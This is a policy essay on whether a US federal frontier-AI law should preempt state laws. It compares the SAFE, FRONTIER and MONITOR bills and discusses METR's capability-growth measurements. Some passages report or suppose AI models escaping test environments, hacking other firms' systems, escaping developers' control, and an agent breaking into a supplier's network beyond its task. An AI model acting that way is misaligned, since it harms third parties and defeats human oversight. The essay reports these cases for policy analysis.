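# Federal AI Law Without State Preemption: Its Effect on the Pace of Frontier Development and Its Chances of Passage

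## What preemption and the pace of AI development mean

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides a state law. Both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence (AI), so any federal AI law raises the question of whether existing state rules still apply. California and New York, among others, have laws for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but Congress has not passed one. A federal law "without preemption" would set national rules for those companies and leave stricter state rules in force. People disagree about whether such a law could slow AI development and whether it could pass.

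### Frontier models and frontier developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators instead count the calculations used in training, which gradually adjust a model to fit its data. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes this approach. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, the statute covers a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That would take a single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second about 3,200 years, or a hundred thousand such chips less than twelve days at full speed.

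The same statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold, according to the insurance-information publisher IRMI. An amendment also replaced the act's earlier test for large developers, which was based on computation, with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

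Both thresholds are rough. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small company with a very strong model avoids the heaviest duties until its sales grow. Goodwin reports that a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, which suggests that California's legislature expected such problems.

### What "pace" can mean

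Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, starts using it for its own research in April, and starts selling it to the public in September. "The pace of AI development" could refer to the April date, the September date, or how much more the model can do than one from a year earlier. A law can change one of these without changing the others. If government reviewers delay the release until December, customers wait three more months, but the company keeps using the model for research.

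The April date matters because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. If that share keeps growing, the process could become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems with less and less human work. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, examined how far this has gone at one leading developer, Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders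 cannot retrace the reasoning.

Some lawmakers and campaigners already treat companies' internal use of AI models as a separate issue. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they govern their internal use of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate in a September letter for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

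### Measuring the growth of capabilities

The best-known yardstick for capabilities is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a large set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and looks at how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. In the standard version the fitted curve has the form

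p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where T is the human time for a task, p the model's chance of completing it, H the time horizon, and b a number that sets how steeply success falls off. When T equals H, the chance is one half.

The name misleads people because a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. A model's success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning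 and cybersecurity, and their clear success criteria make them tidier than most real work.

Horizons have grown exponentially, doubling again and again over roughly equal stretches of time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Growth has since strained the yardstick. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

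H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon doubled every four months, to use an illustrative figure, it would grow eightfold in a year. A law that stretched the doubling time to eight months would reduce that growth to a little under threefold. A single four-month delay would instead set the horizon back by one doubling, after which growth would continue at the old rate.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

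A steady doubling time also doesn't guarantee that the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete rises steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length. The trend is good evidence that AI capabilities are growing very fast on this kind of work, but weaker evidence of exactly what a given model can do.

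Another drawback of using METR's trend to judge a law is that it covers only public models. If a law delayed releases but didn't restrict internal use, the chart could flatten while the strongest models inside the companies kept improving.

### How federal law overrides state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. A federal statute overrides a conflicting state law as long as Congress has the power to legislate on the subject, as it does over interstate commerce.

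In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that it overrides state law, and the wording determines how much state law is overridden. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". State rules on airport zoning, pilot licences and damaged luggage remained in force. Congress went much further with medical devices, barring state requirements that differ from the federal ones, but it had also built a very detailed federal system to replace them.

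A court can find that a federal statute preempts state law even if the statute doesn't say so. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state regulation. In Bullock's example, courts held that the Atomic Energy Act displaced state laws on building and operating nuclear plants, as well as those motivated by concerns about radiation, but many other state laws about the same plants survived. Conflict preemption is narrower. It displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both that law and the federal one, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Obstruction is harder to predict because it depends on how a judge interprets Congress's purpose.

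Congress can remove much of the guesswork by choosing between a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, and a federal ceiling, which they may not exceed. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), which argues against preemption, offers the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. A bill can preserve state laws through a savings clause, but the clause does not always protect them. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a savings clause in federal car-safety law did not prevent conflict preemption, and ruled against a driver who argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. A bill's drafters therefore have to say which state laws they mean to keep, and preferably also say that stricter state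 duties do not obstruct the federal purpose.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a state requires frontier developers to wait 60 days after finishing a model's safety tests before using the model internally.

| What Congress enacts | What happens to the state's 60-day rule |
|---|---|
| A 30-day wait as a floor, with a savings clause for stricter state rules | The rule stands. A developer that waits 60 days satisfies both laws. |
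| A 30-day wait as a ceiling, with an express override | The rule falls, and 30 days is the most that any state can require. |
| A dense federal licensing system, with no wording on state law | A court may find that federal rules occupy the field. The 60-day rule then falls, and so would a state rule of exactly 30 days. |
| A 30-day wait, with no wording on state law | A developer can obey both laws, so the rule probably survives. It falls if a court decides that Congress chose 30 days as a deliberate balance between caution and speed. |
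| A five-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal standard | The state cannot enforce the rule for five years, and developers need not wait at all. Enforcement can resume afterwards. |

The table's last row describes what Congress nearly did in 2025. Alvarez distinguishes a moratorium from preemption because it pauses state authority for a time and does not require a federal standard. Bullock calls the same measure preemption, which seems right in legal terms, since a federal ban on enforcing state law rests on the Supremacy Clause however long it lasts. In practice, the difference is what developers must do in the meantime. More recent drafts have made this distinction less clear. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June proposal from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat,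 that combined a time limit with a federal framework.

### How a bill becomes law

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber's leaders normally send it to a committee, which can amend it, approve it or let it die. A bill that the committee approves may still never get a vote by the full chamber. In mid-September 2026, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that House committees had approved and none that had reached a floor vote.

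The House passes a bill by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The Senate does too, but it must first end debate, which takes 60 of the 100 senators for most bills. A minority of 41 can therefore block a bill by refusing to end debate, a practice known as the filibuster. Bullock calculated in November 2025 that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a preemption bill.

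Under budget reconciliation, the Senate can pass a bill by simple majority rather than needing 60 votes, provided that its contents concern federal spending or revenue. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium tried this. The House approved a ten-year version, and after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, the Republican senator Ted Cruz tied the measure more closely to federal broadband money. Negotiators later cut the term to five years. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it. Alvarez cautions against reading that vote as near-unanimous support for state AI laws, since much of the opposition concerned the way Cruz's team had drafted the text to fit the budget rules. Supporters can also attach a provision to a must-pass bill such as the annual defence authorisation, as Republicans attempted with preemption in November 2025. The provision then doesn't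 need a separate vote, but the defence bill still needs 60 senators to end debate.

Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. If the president vetoes it, Congress can still make it law with a two-thirds vote in each chamber (290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors must introduce it again in the new Congress, where it starts over, usually in committee.

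### The position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Three serious proposals are in circulation, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would preempt stronger state laws. With a month of the session left, all three will almost certainly have to start again in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats are set to hold both chambers then, though President Donald Trump, a Republican, will still have the veto.

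## The case for a federal floor that lets states go further

Supporters of a federal floor want Congress to set minimum duties for frontier developers and let any state demand more. All three frontier bills now in circulation take that form. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who does the testing, whether models must meet a federal standard, and whether a company may go ahead while officials are still deciding.

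### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) wrote the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. They released an outline on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December. It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Beyer said in November that the three were still taking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees, so the wording may change.

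*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists the duties of frontier labs as safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. California already makes developers publish safety frameworks, but SAFE's testing rules go well beyond that. According to Hashim and colleagues, who rate SAFE the strongest of the three bills, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before public or internal deployment. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.

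Testing before internal use matters for the pace of development. If a company wanted to use a model for its own research in April and sell it in September, SAFE's evaluators would have to finish testing it before April. Maloy's own description is milder. She says companies should show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which suggests a deadline closer to the September sale.

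SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency finding should be harder to make, because the danger must be immediate as well as serious. That power would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model in an emergency but would lack most of the testing that might reveal one. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to address pacing directly.

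Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to look for weak points in the customer's own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network, which neither the customer nor the developer wanted. Under ordinary negligence law, the supplier would have to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. If the final text ties liability to what the model did, the supplier would have much less to prove. The developer would then have a reason to fix faults that no federal standard covers.

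### The revised FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan has revised the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte introduced the earlier version in July with Trahan as a cosponsor. It was meant to replace what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls "a patchwork of state regulations" with uniform national rules. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force.

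The July text set duties by the size of the developer and, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, tied coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". That test covers labs that California's revenue threshold misses, since a lab can spend billions on research and sell almost nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the July bill, mentions the research company SSI, which has a reported value of $32 billion and a website of about 320 words. A spending test can cover a company like that years before a revenue test does.

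Under the revised bill, independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would test models. The government could block a dangerous model, but Hashim and colleagues report that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards and call it the least prescriptive of the three. This is a serious weakness because developers would not know in advance what makes a model too dangerous to release, and officials who blocked one would have no agreed standard to cite if the company went to court. Officials may therefore hesitate to use the power at all.

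The best argument for leaving standards out is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. METR's trouble with its own measure suggests that a standard based on today's tests could be out of date before it took effect. Companies might also treat a pass as proof of safety. On this view, Congress should first make companies disclose what they know and have outsiders check it. That order is reasonable if there is time for it, but it lets companies decide the content of safety rules for longer, and most supporters of a federal floor want to end that arrangement.

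### The MONITOR Act

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement called release approval or licensing. As under FRONTIER, independent verification organisations would test the models.

MONITOR differs from the other two bills mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. An understaffed regulator with the power to block releases will tend to let models through, because companies can proceed unless an official acts. If releases need approval, companies have to wait, and the same understaffing delays all of them.

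Approval also gives the executive branch wide discretion. An administration could approve a model from a company it favours with little scrutiny and delay an application from one it dislikes. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

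The government already uses this kind of power without a statute, so a licensing law might narrow its discretion. Congress could list the grounds for refusal, set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons and let companies appeal to a court. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in the summer that an incident involving Anthropic's model Fable showed the need for a framework that was transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate. Whether MONITOR would meet that test depends on how tightly it defines the grounds for refusing a model. A bill that only required approval before release would make the present arrangement permanent.

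The table compares the three bills on the points that matter most for pace and for state law.

| | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Revision of a July House bill | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December 2026 |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
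| Federal requirement | Models must meet government-set safety standards | No binding safety standards | No release without government approval |
| Power to stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous release, or halt a model that is a serious and immediate danger | The government can block dangerous models | The government can withhold approval |
| If officials do nothing after testing | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | The model stays unreleased |
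| Direct limit on how fast capabilities grow | Yes, if CAISI chooses to set one | No | No |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### Keeping state laws in force

Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" that empowers states to adopt stronger protections. Maloy says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". These promises overlap but differ, because a state's own safeguard might have nothing to do with the subject of the federal law. Since 2024, for example, Utah has required some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. That rule is neither stronger nor weaker than a federal test for catastrophic risk, so a savings clause that mentioned only "stronger" laws would leave it unclear whether the clause covered Utah's rule.

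Even when a state law and a federal law cover the same subject, it can be hard to judge which is stronger. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report any of ten kinds of incident, while a state gives them three days but covers only four of those kinds. The state's deadline is stricter, but its law covers fewer incidents. A developer can satisfy both laws by reporting those four kinds within three days and the other six within 15. A safer federal law would therefore preserve every state duty that a company can meet while also obeying federal law, so that judges would not have to decide which law is stronger overall.

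A developer whose model has federal approval for release could also argue that no state may restrict it, because the federal government has already weighed the risks against the benefits. A drug company made a similar argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), claiming that federal approval of its warning label protected it from a patient's lawsuit under state law. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that Congress had not meant the federal labelling rules to displace such lawsuits. But Honda won *Geier* nine years earlier despite a savings clause, so a developer with an approved model could cite that decision as precedent. Schiff could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence stating that approval satisfies only federal law and leaves state duties intact.

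### Why supporters reject self-regulation

The argument for a federal floor starts with the claim that AI companies should not write their own safety rules. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs says, adding that AI companies are policing themselves while their models break out of test environments and hack into other firms' systems. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites social media and foreign interference online as cases where Congress failed to act and left technology companies to regulate themselves.

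ARI and 19 other organisations made this case most fully in their September letter to the Senate. The signatories included consumer groups, AI safety organisations and the Institute for Family Studies. They said that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. They gave the companies some credit for voluntary transparency, but noted that the companies decide how much to disclose. They therefore asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards written by the government.

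Competition makes voluntary rules hard to sustain. If one developer spends two extra months on safety tests, its rivals can use that time to catch up or pull ahead. Each company might accept the delay if all the others did, but none has much reason to go first. A binding rule removes this problem among American companies. Schiff similarly points out that only legislation can require every AI company to host independent monitors, one of the ideas he finds most promising.

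Schiff also notes that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation. That makes it harder to dismiss the demand as hostility to the industry. But a company can sincerely want a law and still prefer one that lets it decide the details. A requirement to publish and follow a safety framework turns a company's promises into legal duties, but the company still decides what to promise. The September letter treats government-set standards as a minimum requirement for any bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE meets that requirement but FRONTIER does not.

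The social media comparison supports the view that Congress tends to act late, after an industry has grown powerful and its products have become hard to change. It is less useful for deciding what the rules should contain. People could see social media posts and study their effects, but some of the worst incidents with frontier models could begin inside a company, with a model the public has never heard of. This strengthens the case for inspectors with access inside companies, as in SAFE, over rules that first apply when a model is released to the public.

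A strict federal ceiling would end self-regulation just as well as a strict floor, so a person can accept everything Jacobs and Schiff say about the companies and still want a single set of national rules. The case for letting states go further has to rest on what could go wrong with the federal rules.

### What a national minimum adds

A federal minimum would cover developers in every state, including those with no frontier AI law. But location matters less for AI than for factories, because a company usually trains one model and sells it across the country. The leading developers have to follow California's rules as long as they do business there. If California makes them plan for catastrophic risks, people in Ohio benefit too, even though Ohio has passed no such law.

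Relying on California still has drawbacks. Its legislature could weaken the law, and people in Ohio have no vote there. A company could also challenge a state rule in court for burdening interstate commerce too heavily. Congress has clear authority over interstate commerce, so a federal rule would be much safer from that challenge.

A federal law could also use resources that states lack. Federal evaluators can draw on classified information about weapons and cyberattacks and work with the intelligence agencies. A federal order to halt a model would apply nationwide at once. FRONTIER's power to block a model therefore adds more to existing law than its transparency duties do, since California already requires much disclosure. For the same reason, SAFE would be the most valuable floor of the three, because disclosure laws cannot replace its inspectors and standards.

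### Acting while Congress stalls

California and New York have acted before Congress. Schiff himself wrote in September that it was fair to ask "whether Congress is asleep at the wheel". If Congress overrode state law and then took five years to update its own, the states could not fill the gap.

If the president signed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin on 1 January 2029, two years after New York's law takes effect. If state laws stayed in force, developers would have binding duties in the meantime. If SAFE overrode those laws from the day of signing, the emergency power would be almost the only frontier safety law in the country for 18 months. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until the federal duties began, but a floor would avoid it without special timing.

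Jacobs says that SAFE "is built to adapt as the technology changes". Under the bill, officials would set the safety standards, and an agency can usually change a standard faster than Congress can amend a statute. This weakens the argument that states should be free to act because Congress is slow, since a well-run agency would leave them less to fix. But the agency could act only within the powers Congress gave it. If a new danger fell outside those powers, a state could respond while Congress debated an amendment.

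States have moved quickly, but their laws so far are fairly modest. California's relies heavily on disclosure and doesn't penalize anyone for having a model that improves too quickly. If SAFE passed in full, its federal inspectors and standards would go further than California's law. States would at first make little use of their freedom to go beyond SAFE, so the value of that freedom would depend on what they did later.

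### Protection against a weak or unenforced law

Supporters of a floor also worry that Congress will pass a law that looks strong but does little. Negotiators may remove the binding standards to win votes. A later administration may understaff CAISI or appoint a Commerce Secretary who never blocks anything. SAFE is strong but still exposed to this risk, because some of its most important provisions, such as CAISI's power to limit how fast capabilities grow, allow officials to act without requiring them to.

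State law can limit the damage. The following sketch scores protection from 0 to 10, with numbers chosen only for illustration. A well-enforced federal law is worth 8, a neglected one is worth 1, and existing state laws are worth 4. Let p be the chance that the federal government enforces its law well. If the federal law overrides state law, the expected protection is

8p + 1(1 − p)

If state law survives, people get at least the state level of protection even when the federal government neglects its duties, so the expected protection is

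8p + 4(1 − p)

At even odds of good enforcement, the expected score is 4.5 for the overriding law and 6 for the law with a floor. With no federal law, people keep the state score of 4. The law with a floor never scores below that, but the overriding law's expected score does fall below it if the chance of good enforcement is less than three sevenths, or about 43%. Passing the overriding law would then leave people worse protected than passing nothing.

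LawAI called GAAIA, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised against passing it as drafted. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The September letter similarly asks Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones.

In this sketch, the benefit of keeping state law is (4 − 1)(1 − p), which shrinks as federal enforcement becomes more reliable, or if state laws are worth only 2 instead of 4. An opponent who thinks California's disclosure rules achieve little would therefore see little benefit in keeping them. The sketch also leaves out the cost to developers of complying with several sets of rules, and it assumes that Congress would pass the same federal law whether or not it preempted state laws. If Congress would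 pass a much stronger law in exchange for preemption, the comparison could favor preemption.

Surviving state laws protect against only one kind of federal failure, the approval of a dangerous model. If the Commerce Department approved one under MONITOR, California could still enforce its own safety duties against the developer. But if the department refused a safe model because the president disliked the company, no state could overrule it, since a savings clause only lets states add to federal restrictions. Only limits within the federal law, such as clear criteria, deadlines and appeals to a court, would protect the company. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process" alongside strong oversight. Due process matters more under MONITOR, because when a release requires approval, an official can stop a model by not replying.

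## The case for one national standard that overrides state laws

If state laws remain as a backstop, developers have to follow several sets of rules, and any large state can impose a duty that Congress decided against. Supporters of a single national standard think these drawbacks are too great and want a federal ceiling. They agree that states should not regulate how companies build AI models, but they disagree about how much federal regulation should replace the state rules.

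### The executive order and the White House recommendations

Trump made this view official policy in an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and argued that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and claimed that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force a model to give false answers. His third complaint was that some states regulate conduct outside their borders.

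A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and cut off some broadband money to the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards.

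Six months later, it had achieved little. In a June 2026 review for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Its task force had one success. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April over the state's AI Act, the department joined the case two weeks later, and a court blocked the act within days. But Colorado's leaders already had doubts about the act, and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department joined. California would probably resist more strongly. Jung also points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the plaintiff has to show that the law is unconstitutional. Congress can override many valid laws at once.

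The administration therefore turned to Congress. In March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations for legislators. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz backed it (Kraus, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, 2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had led the attempt to add a ban on state AI laws to the 2025 defence bill (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

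### Why supporters want one set of rules

Companies train one model for the whole country. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, notes in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025) that a single training run can cost millions or even billions of dollars, so a change that California requires in training reaches customers in every state. He concludes that states should govern how people use AI within their borders, for example in schools or police departments, and leave the building and release of models to the federal government.

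In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs if they want to sell the meat there, even though most of those farmers were in other states. Frazier replies that a farmer can keep a separate herd for California, while an AI company cannot keep a separate model. This is a good argument against a state rule that changes training itself, but a much weaker one against a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which a company can meet without altering the model. Much of California's SB 53 consists of duties like these.

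Supporters also argue that overlapping rules waste time and money. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted about a thousand AI bills in roughly the first four months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. (Thierer is a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.) They warned that if several states copied the annual outside audit New York was then considering, a developer might need different auditors in different states, each using different criteria. Identical wording would not fully solve this. If ten states all required "reasonable care" in developing a model, courts in each state would decide what the phrase meant, and a developer could not be sure of its duties until they had.

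The count of a thousand bills overstates the problem, because most bills fail. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which favours preemption, cites a tally of about 100 measures passed in 38 states. The concern for start-ups also applies much more to some laws than to others. Most start-ups fall below the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties in California's and New York's frontier laws, but Colorado's original act covered ordinary businesses that used AI in hiring, lending or housing decisions. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed it, warned at the time that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition, and asked Congress to step in.

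Supporters of a national standard also worry that one or two large states will set policy for everyone. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, name California, Colorado, Illinois and New York, which together accounted for almost a quarter of the bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in September 2025 that no state was close to setting national policy for AI as a whole, since other states had so far declined to copy Colorado. For frontier models, later events support Frazier and Thierer, because New York amended its law to use California's revenue test. Supporters can fairly complain about California's dominance or about fifty conflicting regimes, but each complaint weakens the other, because the more closely states follow California, the less their laws conflict.

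Supporters of preemption have a stronger argument in national security. The White House describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and security, and Frazier points to the use of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Carnegie also thinks the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, where the federal government is building expertise that states lack. But these are mainly reasons for Congress to regulate, and supporters need a further argument for blocking state laws. They would have one if a state made developers publish test results that intelligence agencies wanted to keep secret, but a state rule requiring developers to report accidents to an emergency office does not interfere with federal security work.

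Finally, supporters fear that delay will help China, a concern that Trump and many congressional Republicans share. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in May 2025 that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow the company down, and added, "I don't think it's in anyone's interest for us to slow down." Whether to slow down is the clearest disagreement between supporters and people who want to pace AI development. Someone who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast could believe Altman's prediction and count it in favour of state laws.

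### What the states would lose

Under the White House text, states could not regulate AI development, punish developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers and their rules on how state agencies use AI. The table draws largely on Kraus's analysis of how this would affect existing laws.

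| Kind of state law | Example | Likely result under the White House text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for frontier developers | SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework | Falls, as regulation of development |
| Incident reporting | SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents | Unclear, because it also covers models already in use |
| Developer liability for what customers do | The duty in Colorado's original act to guard against discrimination by users | Falls where it punishes a developer for someone else's unlawful act |
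| Extra duties for businesses that use AI | Colorado's yearly impact assessments | Falls if the burden counts as "undue" |
| Limits on AI in licensed professions | Nevada and Illinois laws against therapy by chatbot | Unclear |
| Child protection | Bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images | General laws survive; laws written specifically for AI may not |
| Fraud and consumer protection | Ordinary bans on deceptive business practices | Survives |
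| Data centres | Zoning rules on where companies may build | Zoning survives; other data-centre laws may not |
| The state's own use of AI | Purchasing rules for police and schools | Survives |

The rule on development is the strictest of the three. The White House would bar states from burdening the use of AI only if the burden were "undue", which leaves a court some room to uphold a modest state rule. It attaches no such condition to development, so its proposal would preempt a state safety duty on developers no matter how little the duty cost or how useful it was. It would also preempt a state law that made developers wait 60 days before using a new model internally.

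The exception for general laws is harder to interpret. The White House would let states enforce "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws" to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. Kraus notes that lawyers often use "laws of general applicability" to mean laws that do not single out a particular subject. Under that reading, a state could prosecute someone for making abusive images with AI but might lose a law requiring chatbots to have safeguards for teenagers. That would be a smaller exception than Trump promised in December, when he ordered his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state AI laws on child safety.

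On the plain wording, the Nevada and Illinois laws on therapy chatbots should survive. Practising therapy without a licence is already illegal, so banning unlicensed chatbots from doing it does not restrict anything that would be lawful without AI. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, suggested in an interview that the administration also wanted to stop states from banning AI in whole lines of work.

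Liability raises a similar question. A California law bars a developer from arguing in its defense in a civil case that its AI acted autonomously. The White House would shield developers only from penalties for what a "third party" does, and a developer's own model is probably not a third party. If so, someone suing a developer over a network damaged by a runaway agent could still rely on the California law, unless a judge decided that the law regulated AI development.

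### A federal standard or only a bar on the states

"One national standard" can mean either of two policies that differ greatly in what a developer would still have to do once California's law stopped applying.

Some supporters would combine a national standard with new federal protections. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (a "duty of care"), and let the government block unsafe models. A draft from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would override conflicting state laws but let states keep stronger child-safety laws. It would also create a duty of care for chatbot developers and bar minors from using AI companions.

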